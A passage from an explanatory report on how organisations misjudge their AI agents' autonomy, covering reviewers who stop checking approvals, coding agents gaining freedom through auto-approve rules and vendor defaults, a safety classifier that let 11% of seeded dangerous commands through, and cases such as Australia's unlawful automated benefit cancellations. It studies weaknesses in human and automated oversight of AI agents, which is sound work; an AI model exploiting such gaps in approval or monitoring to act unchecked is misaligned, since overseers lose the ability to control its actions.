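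The paper's proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, rotating staff, and planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the machine, so a deployer would have to plant errors sparingly.

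### How approval records mislead managers

An organisation can be slow to notice that its reviewers have stopped checking, because a skipped check usually looks the same in the records as a careful one. Bainbridge observed that plants traditionally made operators fill in a log to keep them attentive, but that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Reviewers can likewise click an approval button without noticing what they are approving.

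The accounts clerk handles 2,000 requests in a month of 20 working days, and 20 of them are wrong. Suppose she checks requests carefully in January and hardly at all by June.

| | January | June | In the manager's monthly report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with a recorded decision | 2,000 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Wrong requests refused | 16 | 1 | Yes |
| Wrong payments made | 4 | 19 | No |
| Average time per request | 4 minutes | 15 seconds | No |

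The agent is just as unreliable as before, and nearly five times as many wrong payments are going out. But the report includes only the errors that the clerk catches, so the agent appears to improve as the checking gets worse. The manager sees that a person has reviewed every request and that refusals have fallen from 16 to one. She could reasonably conclude that the agent has improved and that the control is working. Suppliers are also paid sooner, which looks like another success.

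If the manager asks the clerk whether she reviews every request, she will probably say yes, and she may believe it. Most of the Python programmers who missed a defect were confident in their work. The clerk's answer would match the log, but the match is little extra evidence because the log only records her own clicks.

The software may also record how long each decision took, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. In the Python study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Counting clicks or keystrokes would be less useful, since participants spent a larger share of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Review time can mislead too, because an expert may work quickly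 and a slow reviewer may have stepped away.

By June the clerk's agent has almost complete autonomy over payments in practice, but the level of autonomy the company states for it hasn't changed. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which a count of approvals can't measure. They also warn that poor oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The clerk's name is on all 19 wrong payments, although the company never gave her enough time to check everything and do her other work.

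### Where this explanation applies

An organisation with a human reviewer may understate its system's autonomy in good faith because the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Errors tend in this direction because an approval log easily records a skipped check as completed but rarely records a completed check as skipped. The understatement should be greatest where a system is usually right, sends many requests and makes errors that are hard to trace back to the reviewer. Hiring managers who glance at low-scoring applicants fit this pattern fairly well.

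The experiments show that people miss many errors, but were too short to show checking decline over months. The idea that reviewers gradually stop checking relies more on older vigilance research and self-reports. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that they became "mindless" once they knew the system was doing a good job. The rates at which people missed errors in the experiments may also not apply to workplaces. Researchers planted far more errors than most reviewers meet at work, which probably made participants more alert, but participants also had less to lose than somebody approving real payments.

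Lost attention also cannot explain misjudgements about systems that had no reviewer. The US tax agency did not know that its contractor ID.me used AI to verify taxpayers, so none of its staff could have grown careless about approving that system's decisions. Anthropic misjudged its test machines because it believed, without checking, that they were offline, and approving individual actions more carefully would not have corrected that mistake.

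## How autonomy grows after a system is approved

Even an organisation whose reviewers stay alert can end up wrong about its system's autonomy, because the system keeps changing after approval. Suppose a company approves a coding agent in March. The assessor checks the settings, watches the engineers at work and correctly records that the agent asks a person before it edits a file or runs a command. By December, four things have happened:

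- An engineer got tired of approving Python scripts and chose "don't ask again", so the agent can now run any script it writes.
- The vendor released a new model, which works for longer before it stops to ask a question.
- The engineers liked the results and now ask for whole features, where they used to ask for small repairs.
- A colleague connected the agent to the system that publishes the company's website, using one of the growing number of action tools.

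Each decision was reasonable, and none seemed big enough to need a new approval. The record from March was right when the assessor wrote it, but it now understates the agent's autonomy. Regulators have found firms that check a system only once, and those firms would probably not notice that the record was out of date.

Organisations also tend to err by underestimating an agent's autonomy, because most changes probably give it more freedom. People remove approval prompts that annoy them and seldom have a reason to add new ones, while vendors compete to sell agents that can work for longer. The main exception is that an organisation may tighten its settings after an accident.

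### What Anthropic measured

Some of the most detailed evidence on how supervision changes comes from a usage study Anthropic published in February 2026. One of its two sources is Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a whole session, including each approval, interruption and pause. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software.

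The other source is Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build Claude into their products. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic sees only separate tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as editing a file) and cannot reliably join them into sessions. The study sampled 998,481 of these calls. The researchers could not read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them.

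| Measure | Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Claude Code | October 2025 and January 2026 | Under 25 minutes, then over 45 |
| Sessions with full auto-approve | Claude Code | Users with under 50 sessions and users with 750 | About 20% and over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | Users with about 10 sessions and more experienced users | 5% and about 9% |
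| Human interventions per session | Anthropic's own staff | August and December 2025 | 5.4, then 3.3 |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | Public API | Simplest tasks and complex tasks | 87% and 67% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

The figures for auto-approve and interruptions compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't prove that individuals changed their habits. For auto-approve, Anthropic looked only at people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic thinks the gradual rise reflects growing trust, but adds that some users may just be replacing a default that didn't suit them.

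The figures for Anthropic's staff do compare two dates, and staff intervened less at the later one. That may be because there was less to correct, since Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months. However, Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and whether it had succeeded at them.

### Why averages hide the change

The growth in turn length was at the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. The median stayed near 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable, so somebody who looked only at the typical turn would have seen almost no change.

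Suppose a company's agent completes 1,000 turns a day, of which 990 take 45 seconds and ten take 25 minutes. If the ten long turns stretch to 45 minutes, the median stays the same and the average rises only from about 60 seconds to 72. But the agent now spends 450 minutes a day on long turns instead of 250, and those are the turns in which it can do the most damage before anyone looks.

New users can also hide a change in how existing users work. Suppose ten engineers run 1,000 sessions a month and use full auto-approve in 20% of them. Three months later they use it in 40%, but 30 new colleagues now run another 3,000 sessions a month and use it in 20%. The company's average has risen only from 20% to 25%, while the number of sessions without approvals has risen from 200 to 1,000 a month.

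Anthropic similarly attributes the stable median to the many inexperienced users Claude Code was attracting. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may also help explain why the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people returning from holiday may also have shortened these turns by switching from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

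In the API sample, Claude classified 73% of tool calls as having some kind of human in the loop and 0.8% of actions as irreversible. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound because Claude's "no human" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes classified a call as involving a person when none was involved. That mistake is easy to make when, for example, an agent is moderating a message that a person wrote. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the positive labels were wrong, the true share would be about 66%. A footnote in the study gives the upper bound as 80%, but that is the share of calls with any kind of safeguard, including restricted permissions, so 73% seems the better upper bound for human involvement.

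This upper bound covers only the human involvement visible to Claude. The true share could be higher if many customers review the agent's work later in their own systems. But a person nominally in the loop may not be checking anything.

### Longer runs and different work

An agent's work can also change after approval. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. If a company had approved the agent as a tool for fixing code, that description would have covered less and less of the agent's work.

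In these sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, about five for novices and 12 for experts. An agent may therefore do more per instruction as a team gets better at directing it.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a source outside Anthropic, found that the median Claude Code session in spring 2026 lasted one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Jellyfish studied different users and reports sessions where Anthropic reports turns, so these figures don't show that the longest runs had doubled since January. Some long runs also involved little work. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

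Jellyfish also found that the longest turns held steady at around 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, rose above 150 minutes when people first adopted Opus 4.7, then settled near 90. Anthropic had seen the longest turns lengthen smoothly across model releases and concluded that better models were not the only cause. Jellyfish's data suggest that a new model can bring a sudden jump, at least briefly, although the first people to try it may also be those with the longest tasks.

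A new model can also change how often the agent stops by itself. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The model's own behaviour therefore provided some of the restraint on the agent.

Both of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code cover only interactive sessions. They leave out sessions started by a program, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which probably have the least supervision. Turn length may also become a less useful measure. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions, so a person's prompt may no longer mark the start of a piece of work.

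### Whether people check less or check differently

Anthropic thinks auto-approval and interruptions both rise with experience because users change how they supervise. Beginners approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore argues that legally requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It also describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

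A critic could read the same figures as evidence of less checking. Experienced users interrupt only 9% of turns, and many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. The most common reason people interrupted Claude was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to continue alone. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they interrupt to correct Claude or add context in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

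The API figures are harder to reconcile with better supervision, because human involvement was lower on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, where an agent has more opportunities to go wrong. Anthropic's explanation is that the more steps a task has, the harder it is to approve each one. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that another kind of checking replaced the approvals.

The evidence for an overhang is also fairly weak. Anthropic compared its longest turns, of about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a later METR figure of at least 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. But these estimates are of the time a person would need, not the time the agent runs, so an agent might finish a five-hour task within 42 minutes. The five-hour estimate also assumes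 a 50% success rate, so somebody would still need to find the failures.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know what happens when an agent makes a mistake.

| Evidence | If experienced users supervise differently | If they check less |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors in auto-approved sessions | Users stop most harmful actions in time | Users stop few, and fewer as they gain experience |
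| Timing of interruptions | Soon after the agent goes wrong | Unrelated to the agent's mistakes |
| Work that someone later has to undo, on tasks of similar difficulty | No more common than with manual approval | More common than with manual approval |

The February study has none of this evidence, but a later experiment provides a small part of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

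The experiment is much better evidence of approval fatigue than a high approval rate is, though it has limits. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic was looking for reasons to change its default.

If people who click through prompts stop only about one dangerous command in seven, turning the prompts off removes a weak check. Turning them off greatly raises the agent's permitted autonomy but may raise its exercised autonomy only a little. The experiment supports Anthropic's criticism of manual approval. But it did not test whether experienced users catch mistakes by watching the agent and interrupting it, so it can't show that this works better than manual approval.

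Users seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others. They approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 figure, and 97% according to its August figure, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. This fits the idea that people now supervise at a higher level. However, someone who rejects a plan may just prefer another approach, and the agent may not follow the plan they approve.

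Jellyfish's data appear to support the critic's view, though its measure of supervision seems to depend on typing. In 83% of the longest turns, the person was active for no more than 30% of the time. Jellyfish classes this as low supervision and describes it as letting agents build code "without checking or corroborating". But a person could read everything the agent does and hardly type. In the Python study, programmers typed for a smaller share of the time on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect.

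### New settings and new defaults

A user can give an agent much more autonomy with a setting that looks minor. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command. Another 43%, apparently of all these users, let the agent run a programming language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. An assessor could easily miss how much a one-line rule about Python in a settings file permits.

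Other users removed the prompts altogether, and 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

A vendor can also change the setting for everyone who hasn't chosen one. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes a default under which the agent asked for approval before every file write and command. Auto mode was then an optional preview in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic said it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code unless other settings apply.

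A company could therefore have approved the tool in spring, changed nothing and found by winter that its engineers were no longer prompted for permission in new sessions. Administrators could have prevented this by setting a fixed default for the whole organisation, but someone would have had to know that the original approval depended on a default.

Auto mode may well be safer than the prompts it replaced. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because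 users may choose their mode to suit the task.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

A change can thus make an agent both safer and more autonomous. A classifier may prevent harm, but it isn't a human check. Company records that still list an engineer as approving every command are wrong, even if accidents have become rarer.

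### Business platforms and custom-built agents

Some agents gain much of their autonomy when they are deployed. Of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, 13 are business platforms on which customers build agents for office work. During design, a person sets the triggers, actions and limits by hand. Eight of the platforms offer AI help with this, at levels 1 to 2 on the five-level scale. Once deployed, the agents often run at levels 3 to 5. Staufer and colleagues found that on six products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, an event such as a new email can start an agent, which then works without human involvement.

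The lower range describes how much AI helps a person build the agent, and the higher one describes how much the finished agent does alone. The control a person has during setup may not continue once the agent is live, as with HubSpot's Breeze. Stopping a live agent can also be awkward, since some platforms only let the customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found much closer supervision. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the interviewed teams used predefined workflows, and only one let its agent explore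 freely, in an isolated test environment. The teams deliberately limited autonomy because they struggled to make agents reliable.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Staufer and colleagues used public documents to record the most capable version of each product that a customer could readily set up, so their levels describe permitted autonomy. Pan and colleagues asked builders about particular systems, many of them custom-made. They found respondents largely through professional networks and events, and caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Their survey also ended before many later changes in models and defaults.

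An agent that takes few steps per request can still do a lot of unsupervised work. Fifteen of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. Suppose an insurer's agent takes five steps per claim and handles 400 claims overnight. Its builder could truthfully answer "five steps", even though the agent takes 2,000 before anyone arrives in the morning.

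Human review can also decrease without anyone changing a setting. Some of the teams used an AI model to score confidence in each answer, sent low-scoring answers to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. Suppose a team sends every answer that scores below 0.8 to an expert, and 300 of its 1,000 daily answers score that low. The team then switches to its vendor's new model, which gives higher scores, and only 100 answers fall below 0.8. Experts now receive a third as many low-scoring answers, whether or not the answers have improved. Pan and colleagues found that some teams kept older models running alongside new ones because updates could break their agents. Keeping an older model would also keep the original approval accurate for longer, provided that the team's tools, tasks and settings stayed the same too.

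## How information fails to reach the people responsible

When an agent gains autonomy after approval, somebody usually knows. For example, the engineer who chose "don't ask again" knows that the agent now runs scripts without asking permission. But the person who answers for the agent to a regulator or a court is often several steps removed from that engineer, and the information can be lost at any step.

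A hypothetical retailer uses software that pays any large refund if nobody responds to the request within an hour. Its board asks whether a person controls the refund agent.

| Person | What they know | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The software pays unanswered requests after an hour | A note that reads "fixed refund delays" |
| Customer-service manager | She approves the requests she finds in the queue | "Large refunds need my approval" |
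| Risk officer | The manager's answer, and a vendor's brochure that describes an approval step | "Human in the loop: yes" |
| Board member | A green mark beside the agent's name | An assurance to the regulator that staff approve large refunds |

Nobody in this chain lies, but the board can't ask about the one-hour rule because it receives no sign that the rule exists. The engineer described the change as a fix for delays because delays were the problem he had to solve, and the risk officer's form allowed only a yes or no.

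Safety researchers distinguish between work as imagined, which is how managers and procedure writers think a job is done, and work as done, which is how it actually happens. The two nearly always differ, often for good reasons, because staff meet situations no procedure covers. The Polish clerks who chose questionnaire answers to get the recommendation they wanted are one example of this gap. It becomes dangerous when someone bases a decision or an assurance on the imagined version. An organisation's stated autonomy usually describes work as imagined, while exercised autonomy is part of work as done.

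### Automatic benefit cancellations in Australia

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes one such gap in detail. The Ombudsman, which investigates Australia's federal agencies, examined two of them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets out what unemployed people must do to keep their benefits, such as apply for jobs and attend appointments. Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on penalties. Private companies, called employment services providers, set most people's tasks and report those who miss them.

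Somebody who repeatedly misses tasks enters a "penalty zone", where a third failure can get their payment cancelled. A person whose payment is cancelled loses at least four weeks of income and has to apply again. Before a cancellation, a Services Australia officer considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer decided there was none and recorded the failure, the computer system cancelled the payment automatically.

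Until 8 April 2022 this matched the law, under which the agency "must" reduce or cancel the payment. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so officers had to consider whether cancellation was the right response even when the person had no good excuse. For instance, somebody might miss a morning appointment but turn up that afternoon.

Neither agency changed the software or the officers' procedures. The software did not allow for the new decision, and the officers did not make it themselves. By 4 July 2024 the system had made 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people, and the Ombudsman found them unlawful.

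Human officers were involved throughout, and they did not just approve whatever providers reported. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a follow-up report from December 2025, shows that Services Australia investigated 18,170 reported failures over the same period and rejected 27% of them after talking to the person. An auditor who saw that override rate would reasonably have concluded that the review was meaningful. But the review covered only people's excuses for the failures, so nobody checked the penalties.

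The missing step probably changed the outcome in most cases. DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an officer had applied the new law properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds of the total.

### Who knew what, and when

Most of these dates come from the Ombudsman's August report.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
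| April 2020 | DEWR's IT staff find an unrelated error that keeps people in the penalty zone too long |
| 23 April 2021 | Services Australia asks DEWR what removing "must" would change, and calls a meeting "critically important" |
| 27 April 2021 | The agencies meet, and DEWR repeats that it does not intend to change any processes |
| 8 April 2022 | The amendment takes effect and the automatic cancellations continue |
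| July 2023 | DEWR's assurance staff discover wrong penalties caused by the 2020 error and a later one |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers, advising on something else, warn DEWR that the cancellations may be unlawful |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR's Secretary, its most senior official, pauses the cancellations without a public announcement |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR briefs the Ombudsman's office |
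| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary tells a Senate committee about the 964 people |

For the first 17 months after the amendment, the agencies had all the facts they needed, but different people held them. DEWR's policy team knew that the system cancelled payments automatically and wrongly assumed that the department's lawyers knew too. The lawyers, who told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions", wrongly assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant.

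Services Australia came close to finding the problem a year before the law took effect. It asked DEWR about the bill, DEWR replied that the bill would support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. It could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that view. Both agencies were working quickly on a large bill, and this was a small part of it.

Later checks missed the error because they relied on the assumption behind it. DEWR tested the software against its own business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested it against the law. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions that lacked legal support, but it treated the automatic cancellations as legally supported.

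DEWR later hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone had ever built a way to exercise discretion into the system. Deloitte also found no central team that monitored the combined effect of changes to policy and software. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) replaced this June version with an updated one in September.

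Deloitte's statement also gives a detected error rate below 0.01%, based on 1,326 people affected by known software faults and more than 640,000 cases a month. The 1,326 do not include the 964 people whose payments the software cancelled as its designers intended. Yet every cancellation that the amendment covered was unlawful. A minister who saw only the error rate would have little reason to ask about unlawful cancellations.

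The two reviews differ on when anybody knew about those faults. Deloitte describes two of them as undetected from 2018 until July 2023, but the Ombudsman found that IT staff had identified one in April 2020. One team can know about a fault for three years without the rest of the department learning of it.

### What caseworkers and complaints could have told the department

Information about the people was also lost. Caseworkers at the providers dealt with them directly, but the Ombudsman found that the records passed to Services Australia seemed minimal and generic. In the cases the Ombudsman examined, the outcome depended most on how well people could explain their circumstances to an officer they had never dealt with.

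From July to September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 people who were close to entering the penalty zone and found that 51% were not capable of meeting the requirements their provider had set. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was newly disclosed information. Some people may never have told their provider, while others may have told a caseworker who didn't write it down. Changing the software to let officers weigh a person's circumstances would not have been enough, because officers often didn't know them.

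DEWR also had trouble seeing what the providers were doing. Under its rules, it rated a provider "moderate" on any measure for which it had too little data. "Moderate" officially means that the provider meets expectations, so readers of the published ratings could not tell a satisfactory provider from one that nobody had properly assessed. DEWR and Services Australia received 11,652 complaints between July 2022 and July 2024, 94% of them about providers, but DEWR could not report the outcomes of the complaints about providers. It also could not see complaints that people made directly to their provider.

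The Secretary's decision was communicated just as poorly to the organisations that had to act on it. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still sending a letter that warned of cancellation after the next failure. DEWR does not appear to have updated its guidelines for providers until that June.

### Information that arrived

A rival explanation is that the people responsible were told and didn't act, which fits the period after September 2023 quite well. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice on the lawyers' warning, and almost ten months to pause the cancellations. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk, but concluded that DEWR knew enough to stop once the draft advice arrived in March 2024. To the Ombudsman, DEWR appeared to have passed the risk on to job seekers.

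Missing information therefore explains about 17 of the 27 months, and slow action explains much of the other ten. The Ombudsman doesn't say how many cancellations fell in each period. If they were evenly spread, a little over 600 came before the lawyers' warning and somewhat under 400 after it.

Advocacy groups had warned about automated penalties since the scheme began, including during the parliamentary inquiry into the 2022 amendments. Parliament responded by requiring the Secretary to issue digital protections, but DEWR was still consulting on a draft in September 2026. The warnings were about automation in general and didn't identify the one rule that no longer matched the law, but anyone who took them seriously would have had a reason to check.

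Even a decision by the department's leadership did not reliably stop the software. On 24 September 2024 DEWR paused a second kind of cancellation, which applied to people who had not reconnected with their provider within four weeks. The system then cancelled another 45 people's payments, and DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes. Deloitte urged the department to prevent the system from sending through cancellations that the Secretary had paused.

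Doubts had reached ministers by then. On 29 November 2024, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), an advocacy group, sent the employment minister, Murray Watt, a letter titled *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024). According to ACOSS's *Government not confident in legality of income support system* (2025), neither Watt nor the Secretary could tell senators in February 2025 that they were confident the system was legal.

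The Secretary, Natalie James, said she needed more information before suspending the whole scheme. InnovationAus' *Govt’s employment tech raises legal doubts* quotes her telling the senators, "I can’t not make decisions that the Act requires me to make." Stopping a lawful penalty could also have breached the law. She paused two more kinds of penalty the following week. But when an official has to justify stopping a system and nobody has to justify running it, the system will usually keep running while the official gathers evidence.

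The two explanations call for different remedies. Better records of what the software did, and someone responsible for comparing them with the law, could have shortened the first 17 months. They would have helped much less in the next ten months, when DEWR needed a rule for how much doubt justified stopping the cancellations and who could stop them. An auditor can tell which problem an organisation has by asking for dated documents that show when each person first received the relevant fact and what they did next.

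DEWR resumed two kinds of penalty on 26 October 2026, including the cancellations for not reconnecting, and expects to resume the rest in early 2027. According to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026), advocates object that the government has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions.

### From fixed rules to AI

The Australian system followed rules written by programmers and didn't learn from data. In principle, anyone could have discovered the automatic cancellation by following one case through the system, and the result would have held for every similar case. Two agencies still overlooked it for 17 months. Organisations will probably find it harder to keep track of an AI agent, which may act differently on two similar cases, and differently again after an update.

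The comparison with agents also has limits. The Australian error arose because the law changed and the software was not updated, but with agents the mismatch more often comes from changes to the software that the paperwork doesn't record. Checking each new law against the existing system would have caught the Australian error, but it wouldn't reveal that an agent had gained a new tool. Agents can also leave records in ordinary language, which a manager may find easier to read than code.

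A language model could be told to weigh a person's circumstances, which the Australian system could not do, but this might not satisfy the law. The Ombudsman's guidance says the courts have not clearly settled whether a human must exercise every discretion, and it advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

The division of knowledge seems to be the part of the case most relevant to AI, because policy staff, lawyers and engineers can misunderstand each other's work whether the software follows fixed rules or uses a trained model.

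### What a financial regulator found

In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined AI at a selection of the largest banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, the companies that run pension funds. In a letter to the industry the following April, APRA (2026) described weaknesses at several points between the AI systems and the boards.

Many boards were keen on AI's benefits but lacked the technical knowledge to question management about its risks. They relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, without examining problems such as unpredictable model behaviour. A vendor can explain what its product is designed to do, but a bank's directors are unlikely to learn from a vendor's presentation whether the bank's own staff read the approval requests. Directors who lack technical knowledge may also be given the right fact and fail to act because they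 don't recognise its importance.

The records behind a board's information also have weaknesses. Firms had not yet adapted their identity and access controls for non-human users such as agents. If a log records an agent's actions under an employee's name, no later summary based on it can correct the error. Some staff used AI tools outside approved controls, and in many cases firms had no technical barrier to prevent this and relied on written policies or later detection.

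The firms' assurance work relied on samples and one-off checks, which APRA considers badly suited to models that change or degrade over time. Few firms monitored their models continuously. Many internal audit and risk teams also lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents and automated decisions. A board could therefore receive an honest report that was out of date or based on an audit that never tested an agent's autonomy.

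APRA names no firms and says "many" or "few" without giving numbers, so its letter doesn't show how common each weakness is. The letter also describes no case in which a board misjudged a particular system. The sample covered only large firms. Smaller ones may have fewer specialists, but they may also use less AI.

### What the vendor sees and what the deployer sees

AI increasingly comes inside software that a firm buys for another purpose. A bank might buy a claims or lending product whose vendor rents a model from an AI lab. APRA found that these arrangements can hide the underlying model, its training data and the vendor's own suppliers, which limits how far the firm can assess the system. A manager can order staff to answer a question, but can usually demand from a vendor only what the contract provides. APRA saw little evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates, incident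 notification or changes in how vendors handle data.

Suppose an insurer buys software that settles simple claims and marks the others for review.

| Fact about a claim | Does the vendor know? | Does the insurer know? |
|---|---|---|
| Which model version handled it | Yes | Only if the vendor says |
| Whether the software marked it for review | Yes | Only if the product shows this |
| Whether a claims handler opened the file | Only if the handler works inside the product | Yes |
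| Whether the payment was wrong | Rarely | Sometimes, months later |

Neither company alone can work out the software's exercised autonomy, and exchanging totals may not help. Suppose the vendor reports that the software marked 3,000 of last month's 10,000 claims for review, while the insurer's records show that handlers opened 2,500 files. Both totals are accurate, but handlers may have opened anywhere from none of the marked claims to 2,500 of them (83%), because some or all of the files they opened may have been for other claims. To find the actual share, somebody has to match the two sets of records claim by claim.

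Organisations can rarely get the missing information from other sources. Public documentation on agents is patchy, and a lab that supplies the model often can't link separate requests into one session. Even close cooperation doesn't always prevent misunderstandings, such as the one between Anthropic and its test partner about internet access.

The problem can also arise between two public bodies. Under its agreement with DEWR, Services Australia had to provide only "case studies" of how it applied penalties, and only when DEWR asked for them. The Ombudsman doubted that these would have helped either agency find the unlawful cancellations.

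Vendors have good reasons to limit what they share, such as protecting trade secrets and other customers' privacy. But the insurer can get what it needs without seeing the model's design or anybody else's data. It needs a record for each of its own claims, under a claim number that both companies use, showing the model version, whether the software referred the claim for review, and what it did if nobody responded. It also needs notice before the vendor changes the model or the review threshold. A firm is in the best position to ask for these terms before it signs the contract.

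## Incentives to understate and to overstate autonomy

A firm may prefer not to have better records from its vendor, even if it could get them, because an accurate account of what its AI does alone can cost it money. Whether the firm would rather report more autonomy or less depends on the audience.

Organisations usually benefit from telling regulators, courts and worried customers that a person decides. Solely automated decisions can trigger legal duties, and after a bad decision "our manager reviewed it" sounds more responsible than "the software did it". Investors and buyers, however, usually respond better to claims that the machine does the work. A company whose software works alone can serve ten times as many customers without hiring ten times as many people, which makes its shares more attractive. Buyers who want to cut labour costs will also pay more for a product that needs no staff.

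If incentives explain much of the misjudgement, a firm should overstate autonomy to some audiences and understate it to others. The best evidence that firms overstate autonomy comes from cases where US authorities obtained a company's internal figures.

### Claims to investors

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what US companies tell investors, settled a case against Presto in January 2025. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) sets out the SEC's findings, which the company neither admitted nor denied.

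In September 2022 Presto began installing units that ran on its own technology. The software transcribed each driver's speech for workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who entered every order. The software then read a confirmation back to the driver. Presto said in its filings that the product eliminated human order taking, and in January 2023 it told investors that it had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%.

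Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Suppose a restaurant takes 100 orders, workers abroad enter all of them, and restaurant staff step in on five. Presto's definition gives a non-intervention rate of 95%, but if workers abroad count too, the rate is zero. The narrow definition is useful to a restaurant owner, who wants to know how often staff have to stop other work to take an order. It misleads investors, because Presto had to hire, train and supervise the workers abroad and would presumably need more of them as it grew.

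Presto's largest customer used a different version, which ran on another company's technology, Hi Auto's. Presto reported high automation rates for those units too, using figures that Hi Auto supplied.

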